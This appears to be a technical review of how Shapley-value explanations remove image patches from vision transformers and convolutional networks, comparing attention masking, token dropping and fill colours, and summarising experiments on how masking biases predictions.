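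$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{X}\bigl[f(x_S;\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

with Y the output of the program. The right-hand side is the marginal average. The conditional average instead treats the ear as an observation, so v(ear) includes the likely effect of a snout that nobody has shown to the network.

Janzing and colleagues were partly arguing about SHAP, the widely used software for Shapley explanations. Its creators had defined it with the conditional average but approximated that with the marginal average, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average was the correct choice, so bringing the approximation closer to the conditional average would make the explanations worse.

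Both sides appeal to sensitive attributes such as sex. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a model may ignore a protected attribute, as the law requires, and still appear to use it under the conditional average. In a test on data from 442 diabetes patients, their linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional average also gave credit to the other seven.

Frye and colleagues worry about the opposite error. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The fine-tuned network agreed with the original on 98.5% of the people. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but its conditional value stayed close to the original network's. If the original network was biased, the fine-tuned one presumably was too, since it could infer much the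 same information from the other features.

I don't think

 either result refutes the other. The marginal value correctly reports that the new network hardly responds to the recorded sex, and the conditional value correctly reports that its predictions still vary with sex across real people. Chen and colleagues recommend both averages for this reason: the marginal one to find out which inputs the model's function uses, for example when debugging it, and the conditional one to find out what information its predictions depend on. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) is more pessimistic and advises against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

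Someone debugging an image classifier usually wants to know what the network responds to, which favours the marginal average or a fixed baseline. Both are still open to the objection that they use unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that Baseline Shapley mixes black pixels with pixels from the photograph. The resulting values describe the network's function, but largely on inputs where training never constrained it.

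The conditional average is also hard to compute, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that using the training data instead gives all features equal credit when every feature value is unique. Only the input itself then matches any visible part, so v(S) equals the full score for every non-empty S. Detailed patches almost never recur exactly, so a photograph's heatmap would be nearly uniform. Researchers therefore have to train another model to estimate the average, by inpainting the missing regions or predicting the score directly, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

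### A baseline with a neutral output

Izzo and colleagues propose a baseline at which the network's output lies exactly on the decision threshold, so the model gives the user no reason to decide either way. Defining absence by this effect on the user avoids the question of what absence looks like.

Even a single-layer network with two or more continuous features has infinitely many inputs with the same neutral output, so the threshold alone doesn't determine the baseline. Izzo and colleagues narrow them down by setting every feature to the same percentile p of its own distribution, or to 1 − p if its weight is negative, and raising p until the output reaches the threshold. For deeper networks, they break the calculation into many single-layer ones, and the computation required for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

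The results, all on tabular data, are mixed. One test, called ROAR, replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with their averages, retrains the model and measures how much its performance drops. Averaging over baselines from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit card data.

A more basic difficulty for images is that a neutral output may mean the evidence cancels out rather than that there is none. A picture of half a cat and half a dog could be perfectly neutral for a network that separates cats from dogs, but using it as a fill would paste pieces of both animals into the photograph. Neutrality also fixes only v(∅), not the scores of partly filled images.

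### Where attention masking fits

The transformer architecture allows attention masking but doesn't define what the resulting score means. Masking meets both conditions for a subset extension, since the score depends only on the visible patches and masking nothing gives the ordinary score. It also needs no reference image. But an ordinary vision transformer always received all its patches in training, so it hasn't been trained to predict from only some of them. Covert and colleagues point out that such partial inputs are still off-manifold and that the predictions may not behave as desired.

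Training on masked images can give the score a meaning. If each training image has a random set of patches masked and the network must still predict the label, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the frequency of each class among images that share the same visible part, p(y | x_S). This equals the conditional average if the network's full-image predictions are also correct probabilities. Fine-tuning a surrogate on masked images to match the original model's full-image predictions gives the conditional average of those predictions instead. Both results are exact only for a perfectly trained network, and *Explaining by Removing* adds that the choice of mask must be independent of the image. If the masks covered dogs more often than cats, their positions would reveal information about the label.

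This training also changes what the explanation describes. In the copied-feature example, a surrogate has to learn to use x₂ whenever x₁ is missing, because it can't otherwise predict the original model's output. Crediting x₂ is accurate for the surrogate but not for the original model, which never uses x₂. The objection of Janzing and colleagues therefore applies when a surrogate is used to explain another model. It is weaker when the network being explained was trained with masking from the start, because that network does use some patches to make up for missing ones.

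## How a vision transformer can leave patches out

A vision transformer computes a class score from pixels in several steps, and software can remove a patch at any of them. Depending on the step, the removed pixels may still affect the score, or the values that replace them may affect it. Attention masking and token dropping can avoid both problems, and in a standard model they give the same result.

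### From patch to class score

The model reads patch i as a vector xᵢ of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 normalised pixel values and turns it into a token:

$$z_i=E\,x_i+b+p_i$$

The matrix E and the bias b are the same for every patch, and pᵢ is the position code. The model later predicts the class from an extra token, the class token, which contains no pixels.

In each self-attention layer, the model computes three vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value u. Token i gives token j the score sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√h, where h is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

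$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,u_j$$

The model adds oᵢ to token i, and a small network then processes each token separately. (Each layer runs several of these attention computations in parallel, which doesn't affect the argument.) After the last layer, a linear classifier computes the class scores from the class token.

There are five places to intervene:

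| What the software changes | Can the removed pixels still affect the score? | Does something take the patch's place? |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels, by painting them one fixed colour | No | Yes, a token computed from that colour |
| The patch embedding, by substituting a fixed vector | No | Yes, that vector |
| The attention scores, before the softmax | No, if masked in every layer | No |
| The attention weights, after the softmax | Yes | No |
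| The token sequence, by deleting the token | No | No |

### Before or after the softmax

Suppose a token's attention scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

To remove the second token before the softmax, the software replaces its score with a large negative number. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the other two weights become 7.39/8.39 = 0.881 and 1/8.39 = 0.119. They sum to 1, as they would if the softmax were computed over those two tokens alone.

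Setting the second weight to zero after the softmax leaves 0.665 and 0.090. Their ratio is correct, but they sum to only 0.755, so the attention output shrinks by about a quarter. The model then adds this smaller output to a token that hasn't shrunk, which changes the balance between the two.

The amount of shrinkage also depends on the removed patch. If its attention score had been 3 instead of 1, the remaining weights would have summed to 0.29. Two images with identical visible patches can therefore get different classifier scores because of what the hidden patch contains. This violates the condition that v(S) dep​end only on the regions in S.

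Covert and colleagues tested this variant because vision transformers often apply dropout, a training technique that sets random values to zero, at the same point. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum would fix the problem in this example, since 0.665/0.755 = 0.881, but the result would be the same as masking before the softmax.

### Why masking can equal dropping

If the software masks the removed patches before the softmax in every layer, the weights for a coalition S are

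$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\in S\cup\{\text{class}\}}e^{s_{im}}}\quad\text{for kept } j,\qquad a_{ij}=0\quad\text{for removed } j$$

Covert and colleagues state that a prediction from the class token is then the same as if the model had received only the kept tokens. Each kept token starts with the same value in both cases, because the model computes it from the token's own patch and position. In the first attention layer, the model updates each kept token with a weighted sum over the kept tokens and the class token, and the weights are the same in both cases. The remaining steps process each token separately, so they can't introduce a difference. The kept tokens therefore enter the second layer with identical values, and the same argument applies to every later layer. The class token, which the classifier uses for its prediction, is also identical.

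When the software uses masking, the removed tokens still exist, but the mask stops other tokens from attending to them. The removed tokens still attend to the kept ones and collect information from them, which has no effect on the class token.

The choice between masking and dropping is therefore practical. Dropping half the patches reduces the number of attention scores to about a quarter, which saves time when an explanation needs thousands of model runs. But hardware is most efficient when all sequences in a batch have the same length, and dropping patches produces different lengths because coalitions differ in size. Covert and colleagues keep all the tokens and mask the removed ones. Jain and colleagues delete tokens, pad shorter sequences with dummy tokens and mask those.

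Jain and colleagues drop tokens after adding the position codes, so the remaining patches keep their original positions. If they deleted patch 5 before adding the codes, patch 6 would get patch 5's code and every later patch would also move up one position.

When every patch is removed, only the class token remains, so v(∅) is the same for every image and doesn't depend on a fill colour. It still depends on the model, which may give some classes higher scores than others even when its only input is the class token.

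### Mask tokens and empty tokens

Filling a patch with zeros after normalisation makes xᵢ = 0, so its token becomes

$$z_i=b+p_i$$

A vision transformer embeds a patch by multiplying its pixel values by a matrix E, then adding a bias b and a position code. A patch filled with zeros therefore becomes a fixed vector, b, plus the position code. A patch filled with any other single colour c also becomes a fixed vector, Ec + b, plus the position code. Painting removed patches one colour is therefore equivalent to using a mask token, and changing the colour changes the token. Covert and colleagues point out this equivalence for zero fill.

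BERT, a language model, is trained to predict hidden words using a mask token. A standard image classifier isn't trained to treat b as a sign that something is missing. The same token also represents a patch that really is plain grey, so that patch gets a Shapley value of zero. A separate mask token, unlike any patch in the image, would avoid this second problem.

A mask token would still take part in attention, however. In the earlier example with scores 2, 1 and 0, replacing the second token with a mask token whose key is zero would change its score to 0. Since e⁰ is 1, the weights would be 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. Under attention masking, the two real tokens have weights of 0.881 and 0.119. If there were eight such mask tokens instead of one, they would together take 49% of the attention.

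Setting the whole token to zero doesn't guarantee even a zero score. Vision transformers normally rescale each token before attention and add a learned constant, so a token of zeros can still have a non-zero key and value. After the first layer, the token also contains information from the visible patches, and other tokens can attend to it.

Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) seem to use this kind of replacement in their paper on *SVARM-IQ*, a sampling method for estimating interactions. They explain a vision transformer that cuts a 384×384-pixel image into 144 patches, which they group into 9 or 16 players so that they can evaluate every coalition. Their overview lists the removal strategy as "Token Removal", but in the detailed description they set the tokens of absent players to "the empty token". If so, the sequence keeps its full length. When only one of 16 players is present,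 135 of the 144 patch tokens are empty, and the other tokens can attend to all of them.

Using an empty token isn't attention masking, whatever vector the token is. The reported interactions may therefore include effects of both the empty tokens and the missing content. In the same paper, Kolpaczki and colleagues explain a language model by deleting words, which shortens the sentence.

### Where masking the scores is not enough

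Some vision transformers predict the class from the average of all final patch tokens instead of from a class token. A removed token still contains information from its own pixels after the last layer, and an ordinary average would include it. Covert and colleagues therefore average only the kept tokens, dividing their sum by the number kept. With 49 of 196 patches left, dividing by 196 would make the result four times too small. If the model has no class token, removing every patch leaves nothing to average, so v(∅) needs a separate definition.

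Other designs mix neighbouring patches outside the attention layers. Some models start with several convolutional layers, known as a convolutional stem, and form tokens from their output. The token for a kept patch then contains information from the removed patch beside it, which later attention masking cannot remove. Removing it requires changing the pixels before the convolutions, which again requires choosing a fill value.

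Overlapping patches cause a similar leak. If a model cuts out 16×16-pixel patches every 8 pixels, most pixels belong to four patches. To remove a 16×16 region that lines up with one patch, the software has to drop all nine patches that overlap it, which also removes some information about the surrounding area.

The widely used Swin Transformer restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring tokens. Masking works inside a window as it does in a full image, although deleting tokens would leave windows of unequal size. Leaving patches out is harder between stages, where Swin merges each 2×2 block of tokens into one. The merging step requires values for all four tokens, so a missing token's values must still be filled in.

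### Masks that start at a later layer

Masking is equivalent to dropping patches only if the mask also starts at the first layer. Sumiyasu and colleagues tested masks that run from layer k to the last layer. Before layer k, the kept patches and the class token can collect information from patches that the mask later hides. The score then depends on the removed pixels, and even v(∅) varies from image to image. If the mask starts only at the last layer, the class token may already contain most of what the model needs to identify the object, which could leave very little of the score for the Shapley values to divide among the patches.

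The experiment used MoXI, which starts with no patches and repeatedly adds the one that raises the class score most. That increase is the sum of the patch's own effect and its interaction with the patches already chosen. Sumiyasu and colleagues applied MoXI to a small vision transformer, ViT-T, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly. They chose patches using masks that started at different layers, then gave the model only the chosen patches and measured its accuracy. Accuracy rose faster when the masks started at earlier layers.

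This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured accuracy by removing the unchosen patches right after the embedding step, which is equivalent here to masking from the first layer. MoXI with a first-layer mask therefore chose patches under almost exactly the conditions used in the test, while the versions with later masks optimised for different conditions. The stronger reason to mask from the first layer is that the "removed" patches are otherwise still partly present.

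### What explanation software does

Published code doesn't always make the removal method easy to identify. *Explaining a Vision Transformer* is a tutorial for shapiq, a Python library that computes Shapley values and interactions. It divides a 384×384-pixel image into a 3×3 grid of players and uses the probability of the top class as the value function. Its only description of removal is that the software "handles patch masking internally", which could mean attention masking, a mask token or painted pixels. One of the *SVARM-IQ* experiments has the same image size and number of players and uses empty tokens, but the library may use a different method.

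The tutorial's output also doesn't show the score of the fully masked image. It lists the baseline value as exactly 0, and the nine Shapley values add up to 0.037, the value given for the full image. A softmax classifier never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so the library has presumably subtracted v(∅) from every coalition's score. This doesn't change the Shapley values, but a user can't tell from the output whether the classifier already favoured the class when the image was fully masked.

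The tutorial covers only a transformer. For ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, Kolpaczki and colleagues divide each image into 14 superpixels and fill the absent ones with grey. They call this "Superpixel Marginalization" in their overview. Marginalisation normally means averaging the score over many replacements, but they describe only the grey fill in their detailed description.

Users can test an implementation by replacing the pixels of the removed patches with noise before running the model. The score shouldn't change. If it does, the software zeroes attention weights after the softmax, applies the mask too late or includes removed tokens in an average. An implementation that substitutes a mask token would also pass this test, because it discards the original pixels. To detect a mask token, users can delete the removed patches' tokens and compare the scores, which should match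 up to rounding error if the software masks attention properly.

### What remains after exact removal

Even exact removal leaves the model with an unusual input. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so together they show which patches are missing. In a Shapley calculation, the pattern of missing patches carries no information about the image, because the coalitions are random. It can carry information when an explanation is used to choose which patches to remove, as in tests that retrain the model on the remaining patches.

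Leaving out patches also gives the model fewer tokens to attend to than it had in training. A standard ViT-B/16 always trains on 197 tokens, including the class token. If the class token's attention were spread evenly, each token would have a weight of 0.5% in training, but 5% when only 19 patches and the class token remain. With no patches left, the class token attends only to itself. Later layers may therefore receive values that differ from those in training, even though no fill was added to the image. As with a fill, any part of this effect that depends only on the number of patches can distort interactions but not the ranking of patches.

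Token removal also can't be partial. That suits Shapley values, where a player is either present or absent, but it rules out some other explanation methods. For example, Jain and colleagues couldn't use token removal with a method that gives every patch a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights using gradients.

Players whose borders don't follow the patch grid need an extra rule. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch belongs to a removed region. They apply this rule to superpixels and to squares of various sizes, including 28×28 pixels. In an 8×8 grid of such squares, the borders cut through 132 of the model's 196 patches. Removing one square from the full image drops four, six or nine tokens, although the square covers an area of only about three patches. When a coalition contains only one square, one token remains.

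This rule can also create interactions between neighbouring squares. Suppose a patch lies across the border of two squares and would raise the score by 1 if it were visible. The model receives the patch's token only when both squares are present, so together they add 1 that neither adds alone. This is an interaction of +1, even if the model simply adds up the evidence from its patches. Keeping the token if either square is present gives an interaction of −1 instead. Players made of whole patches, as in the 7×7 grid of Nagarajan and colleagues, avoid the problem.

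## Tests of what models predict on masked images

Researchers can test how missing patches affect a network by masking some of them and comparing its prediction with the one for the whole image. Later work builds on two such experiments from 2022. Jain and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, and Covert and colleagues compared several ways of removing patches within a single transformer. Both experiments measured predictions rather than Shapley values, but they are relevant here because Shapley values are averages of differences between such predictions.

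### Black squares and mazes

Jain and colleagues took every fifth image of ImageNet's validation set (10,000 images) and removed 16×16-pixel patches step by step. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The networks are similar in size (26 and 22 million parameters), and both were trained on ImageNet with only random crops and mirror images as augmentation. Popular augmentations such as CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, would have given a network an unfair advantage by training it on patched-up images.

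They removed patches at random, most salient first, or least salient first. They ranked the patches by salience using the gradients of a standard ResNet-50 and used the same removal order for both networks.

When a random half of the patches were black, the convolutional network, ResNet-50, concentrated its predictions on a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The masked image does resemble a crossword puzzle, because it is full of black squares. For the same image, ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

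Jain and colleagues summarised the drift by the entropy of the predicted labels across all images. Entropy is highest, about 10 bits, if each of the 1,000 classes is predicted equally often, and zero if every image gets the same label. As patches were removed, it fell sharply for ResNet-50 and stayed high for ViT-S. Entropy must eventually fall for any model, because all images are identical once every patch is gone. But ResNet-50's predictions were already concentrated in a few classes when half of each image was still visible.

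A stricter test of this drift compares the network's predictions with the conditional average, which is the best guess at the full image's score from the visible part. Averaged over all images, these guesses equal the average full-image score, so random masking should leave the mean probability of "maze" near 0.1%. The experiment counted top labels instead of averaging probabilities, and those counts can shift without any bias. But if "maze" became the top label for 5% of the images, its mean probability could stay at 0.1% only if it averaged 2% or less on those images. A large increase in "maze" labels is therefore hard to explain without a bias.

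### Flipped labels

The second measurement was the share of images that kept their original label. ResNet-50 changed its labels quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. That order should have helped it, because the saliency ranking came from the same kind of network. ViT-S kept most of its labels even with large parts of the image missing. Jain and colleagues conclude that the label changes come more from the black squares than from the lost content.

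A fill effect that depends only on the number of black patches can't change the ranking in a heatmap, so comparing the three orders is more informative than looking at any one curve. With the same number of patches blacked out, ResNet-50's predicted labels flipped rapidly in all three orders, though not to the same extent. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on the amount of black rather than its position. The evidence is weak, though, because a label flips when two classes change places, and that gives little information about how far either score moved.

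They also used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to measure whether the new labels made sense. Two breeds of dog are close together in WordNet, while a dog and a crossword puzzle are far apart. Among images whose label had changed, ResNet-50's new labels were largely irrelevant to the picture by the time 25% of it was masked, while ViT-S's were related classes. This comparison probably makes ViT-S look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only changed labels. The first labels to change are likely to be close calls between similar classes, and these make up most of the changed labels for a model that changes few.

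Jain and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to how people use removal in practice. They trained both architectures to list the objects in photographs from MS-COCO, which covers 80 kinds of object and has a box drawn around each instance. They then removed the people from 21,634 photographs, leaving any area that also lay inside another object's box, and compared the lists of other objects before and after. The transformer's lists changed less, though some change could be correct. If a network recognises a tennis racket partly by the player, removing the player should lower the score for "racket".

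### Other fills, networks and patch sizes

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the dataset's mean colour, with one random colour per image and with a random colour for every pixel, and the findings closely matched those for black fill. Mean fill is still common in current Shapley work, but on this evidence it doesn't solve the problem for a standard convolutional network.

Blurring the removed patches reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The researchers could still roughly tell the class of a fully blurred image by eye, so the bias may be smaller partly because blurring removed less information.

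The pattern was also much the same in ResNet-18, Inception V3 and VGG-16, and in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. It recurred on CIFAR-10 after the researchers enlarged the photographs to 224×224 pixels.

Shapley explanations often use players larger than 16×16 pixels. Jain and colleagues tested squares 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels wide and found the bias in ResNet-50 at every size. It was weaker with very large squares, which create fewer edges for the same masked area. The bias also appeared with superpixels, as blacking out 50 of them still affected ResNet-50 significantly in images that divided into more than 130.

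### Architecture and removal method

In the headline comparison, ResNet-50 and ViT-S differ in architecture, and the researchers also removed image patches differently for each network. Either difference could cause a gap between them.

An appendix partly separates the two by adding ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. Jain and colleagues found the following order on all three measures (the spread of labels, the flips and the relevance of new labels):

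| Network | Patches painted black | Tokens dropped |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Strongest bias | Impossible |
| ViT-S | Significantly weaker bias | Weakest bias |

In the first column, both networks receive images masked with black squares. The transformer did significantly better than the convolutional network, so token dropping only partly explains its success. The bottom row compares removal methods for the transformer, and dropping the tokens improved the results further. Jain and colleagues mention earlier work consistent with the first comparison, in which convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than vision transformers as larger regions were masked.

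The results are curves without published values, so they don't show how much of the gap each step accounts for. Even the first column doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two networks had the same augmentation but their training otherwise differed. ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) with plain stochastic gradient descent, while ViT-S followed a published recipe for transformers.

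The transformer's advantage under black fill may come partly from masked squares that align with its patches. A 16×16 black square on the patch grid covers exactly one token, so no token contains an artificial edge. A convolutional filter at the border of the same square mixes black with real pixels. If alignment does contribute, a transformer would lose some of its advantage with players whose borders cut through its patches, such as the 28-pixel cells of an 8×8 grid.

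The appendix is the most relevant part of the study for explanations that give a vision transformer painted-over images, as several recent ones do. It suggests that painting over images harms a vision transformer's predictions less than a ResNet's, but more than necessary.

### Training with missing patches

If black squares confuse a network because they were absent from its training images, training with black squares should help. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of both networks on images with a random half of the patches removed. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped them for ViT-S. The new ResNet-50 could lose far more patches than the old one before its predicted labels changed. ViT-S behaved much as before, and they conclude that transformers don't need this training if the software drops tokens.

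A convolutional network can therefore learn to treat black squares as missing content. This doesn't prove that the fill caused every earlier flip. Training on half of each picture also pushed the new network to use evidence from more of the image, which makes its predictions less sensitive to masking. An explanation of the new network may not hold for the old one.

Users who can reach a model only through an API also can't retrain it, so *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a lighter correction.

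### Seven removal methods in one transformer

Covert and colleagues avoided the architecture problem by using ViT-Base throughout. They trained it on ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), MURA (bone and joint X-rays classified as normal or abnormal), and Oxford-IIIT Pets (photographs of 37 breeds). Then they removed random patches in seven ways.

Five of these used the original classifier without fine-tuning: attention masking before the softmax, attention masking after the softmax, pixels set to zero, token embeddings set to zero, and random patches from the dataset. The other two used a surrogate, a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on partly masked images, with either attention masking or zeroed pixels. The classifiers were trained for 25 epochs, and the surrogates were fine-tuned for another 50.

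The score was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full-image prediction p and the masked prediction q:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

It is zero if the two predictions assign the same probability to every class y, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. It also reflects a loss of confidence that does not change the top label, which a count of flipped labels does not.

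With less than 25% of the patches missing, most methods did well, especially on ImageNette, whose large objects remain recognizable when a few patches are missing. As more patches went missing, the predictions of all five methods without fine-tuning began to diverge from the full-image predictions. The two fine-tuned versions did about equally well, and better than the others at every level of masking. Results were similar for accuracy against the true labels.

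This conflicts somewhat with the conclusion that transformers don't need training with missing patches. The training masks may explain part of the difference. Jain and colleagues always removed half the patches, so they never trained their new network on nearly empty images. Covert and colleagues drew the number of visible patches uniformly between none and all, then picked that many at random. Shapley values also give every coalition size the same total weight, so this training covers the images that the explanation needs. The experiments also used different model sizes and datasets, and neither tested which difference matters.

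The two fine-tuned versions tied, so once the model has learned what zeroed pixels mean, ignoring patches altogether gives no measurable advantage in these predictions. This is consistent with the retrained ResNet-50, which learned to handle black fill. The heatmaps can still differ when the predictions are equally good, because a patch that matches the fill gets no credit under zero fill but can get some under attention masking. Tests on random patches of ordinary images would rarely detect this difference.

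### What the fine-tuning aims at

The surrogate g starts as a copy of the classifier f. For each training image X, the software draws a random coalition S and adjusts g to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,g(X_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The surrogate's training target is always the original model's prediction for the full image. Training uses no true labels, so the surrogate also learns to reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

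To find the best possible surrogate, fix one visible part x_S and consider all the images that share it. Their average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y f_y(X)\log f_y(X)\,\Big|\,x_S\Bigr]-\sum_y \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(X)\mid x_S\bigr]\log g_y(x_S)$$

The first term doesn't contain g, so training can't change it. The second depends on f only through its average over the matching images, which is the conditional average. For a fixed p, −Σ p log q is smallest when q equals p, so the best g returns that average.

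In the earlier snout example, the breed's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 (with an owner) or 0.5 (without). The surrogate's average loss is 0.255 if it predicts 0.9, 0.184 if it predicts 0.5, and 0.102 if it predicts the conditional average, 0.7. No prediction has a lower average loss, because the snout doesn't show whether there was an owner.

Covert and colleagues scored the seven removal methods with the same divergence, so each score includes that unavoidable remaining loss. At a given level of masking, this loss is the same for all seven. The gaps between their curves therefore equal the gaps in their average distance from the conditional average, apart from sampling error.

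The test thus favours one definition of absence. Two methods had been trained to minimise the same divergence, so they were expected to beat the other five, even though the scoring used separate images. A method that perfectly implemented the marginal average would score worse wherever patches are related, because that average ignores what the visible patches imply about the hidden ones. Random patches may also have scored worse than they should have if each masked image received only one draw, because averaging predictions over several draws can only lower the expected divergence. The comparison is fairest among the four untuned methods that don't use random draws, and between the two fine-tuned methods.

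### Nearly empty pictures

Good predictions with a quarter of the image missing seem reassuring, but they may have little bearing on a Shapley explanation. Write v̄(k) for the average class score over all coalitions of k patches. Restoring patches in random order passes through a random coalition of every size, so all the Shapley values together add up to

$$\sum_i \phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\bigl[\bar v(k+1)-\bar v(k)\bigr]$$

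Each bracket is the net credit from increasing the number of visible patches from k to k + 1. A curve of the average prediction against the number of visible patches therefore shows which coalition sizes the credit comes from. Where the curve is flat, individual patches may still gain or lose credit, but the gains and losses cancel.

Covert and colleagues report enough to locate much of the credit. As a control for their explanation tests, they removed patches in random order and averaged the probability of the true class over the whole course from full to empty image. All the models in this table could handle missing patches, either through fine-tuning or, in one case, through masking in the classifier's own training:

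| Model | Images | Average probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, fine-tuned | ImageNette | 0.907 |
| ViT-Small, fine-tuned | ImageNette | 0.934 |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuned | ImageNette | 0.951 |
| ViT-Large, fine-tuned | ImageNette | 0.956 |
| ViT-Base, trained with masking | ImageNette | 0.957 |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuned | Oxford-IIIT Pets | 0.845 |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuned | MURA, predicted abnormal | 0.847 |

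The fine-tuned ViT-Base's probability curve on ImageNette averages 0.951, which is 0.049 below certainty. If the curve never falls as patches return, it can't stay below 0.5 for more than a tenth of the way, because that would put its average more than 0.049 below certainty. The average probability must therefore exceed 0.5 once about 20 of the 196 patches are visible. It starts near 0.1, the best guess among ten classes of similar size when nothing is visible. The total rise is at most 0.9, so at least 0.4 of it, or over two-fifths of the credit, comes from images with roughly nine-tenths or more of their patches missing.

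Those are the pictures where the untuned methods' predictions had moved away from the full-image predictions. An implementation that handles 25% masking well could still produce a heatmap that depends mostly on its behaviour at 90%. The same calculation is looser for the Pets photographs, where the curve only has to pass 0.5 before about a third of the patches are visible.

By contrast, if blacking out a few squares is enough to disrupt a network, its average score drops as soon as masking begins, so much of the credit comes from nearly complete pictures. Frye and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits with marginal replacements. Two classifiers' heatmaps of the same photograph can therefore depend on quite different masked versions of it, even if the classifiers are equally accurate on whole images.

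Training with masks from the start gave an average of 0.957 (95% confidence interval about ±0.004), close to the 0.951 (about ±0.005) from fine-tuning afterwards. This suggests that both methods lead to similar stability, at least with ten easy classes.

### Stable predictions and correct explanations

A value function can be perfectly stable but uninformative. If it returned the full-image score for every coalition except the empty one, no label would flip and the KL divergence would be zero for every image with at least one visible patch. But all 196 patches would get the same Shapley value, regardless of which ones the classifier relied on.

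Information leaking from masked patches tends to make predictions steadier. Blur may have kept ResNet-50's predictions steadier partly because the "removed" patches were still recognisable, which would count as a success under a stability score. Replacing the hidden pixels with noise, as in the test for attention masking, would expose the leak.

Instability under masking can also be correct. If a classifier identifies a breed by the owner's jacket, covering the jacket should change its prediction, and a method that prevented this would hide the flaw the explanation was supposed to find. The surrogate could hide such a flaw because it learns to infer the missing jacket from whatever usually appears with it, so its prediction may change little when the information the original model used is gone. In the copied-feature example, this kind of inference gave half the credit to a feature the model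 never used.

Errors in predictions also do not translate directly into errors in explanations. The ranking of patches stays the same if an effect depends only on the number of black patches, even when that effect is large. A small effect that occurs only beside the dog's ear can shift credit to the wrong patch. Jain and colleagues therefore also compared LIME explanations across fill colours and tested the effect of removing the top-ranked regions.

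### Newer backbones

Both experiments used models that are several years old, and training methods have changed since. Some popular vision transformers now train on images with hidden patches before they learn any classes. A masked autoencoder (MAE), for example, learns to reconstruct images from a small share of their patches. This pretraining might make later fine-tuning on masked images less necessary.

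Kang, Anzaku and colleagues provide indirect evidence in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025). They compared three vision transformers on ImageNet: one trained with labels from the start, one pretrained with MAE, and one pretrained with DINO, which learns without labels by matching different views of an image. For each model, they ranked the patches by how much dropping each one alone lowered the probability of the correct class, then masked the top 20, about a tenth of the image. The probability fell by an average of 0.20 for the supervised model, 0.21 for DINO and 0.08 for MAE. When they ranked the patches with GradCAM, a gradient method, it fell by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively.

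MAE was thus the steadiest under both rankings. Pretraining with hidden patches may explain this, but the MAE model may also spread its evidence over more patches, so that no set of 20 matters much. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only light masking, where Covert and colleagues found that most methods work.

Kang and colleagues also show eight images that their transformers classify correctly with some tokens discarded, while ResNet-50 misclassifies the masked versions. It labels a panda as a soccer ball, a corgi as a doormat and a brambling, a small bird, as a crossword puzzle. These examples resemble the 2022 findings but don't provide an error rate. Kang and colleagues argue that discarding tokens keeps the input within the model's natural range. This is plausible for their main method, which drops one of 196 tokens, but removing a single token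 from the full image has a weight of only 1/196 in a Shapley value.

In *Salvage*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) applied the fine-tuning recipe to a newer model, a ViT-Base with pretrained weights from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. They followed the earlier schedule of 25 epochs of ordinary training and 50 on masked images. They noticed that the predicted class often has a high probability under nearly all random masks, or a low one under nearly all of them, which makes it hard to learn which patches matter. They therefore chose masks that hide or keep the patches with the highest estimated importance.

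The experiments compare ways of explaining the fine-tuned classifier, so they don't test whether the DINOv2 model needed the 50 extra epochs, given that its pretraining already includes predicting hidden patches. Running the seven-way comparison on that model before and after fine-tuning would test this.

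## Comparisons of explanations made with different baselines

A fill that changes a network's predictions can also change its explanations, but the predictions don't show by how much. Explaining the same prediction several times while changing only the fill measures this directly. Jain and colleagues did this with LIME, an explanation method closely related to the Shapley value.

### Eight fill colours

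LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour on masked copies of one image. Jain and colleagues made 1,000 copies of each image, masked a random set of patches in each copy, and recorded each copy's logit for the class the network predicted on the full image. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict this logit from which patches were unmasked. A patch's LIME score is its weight in that model.

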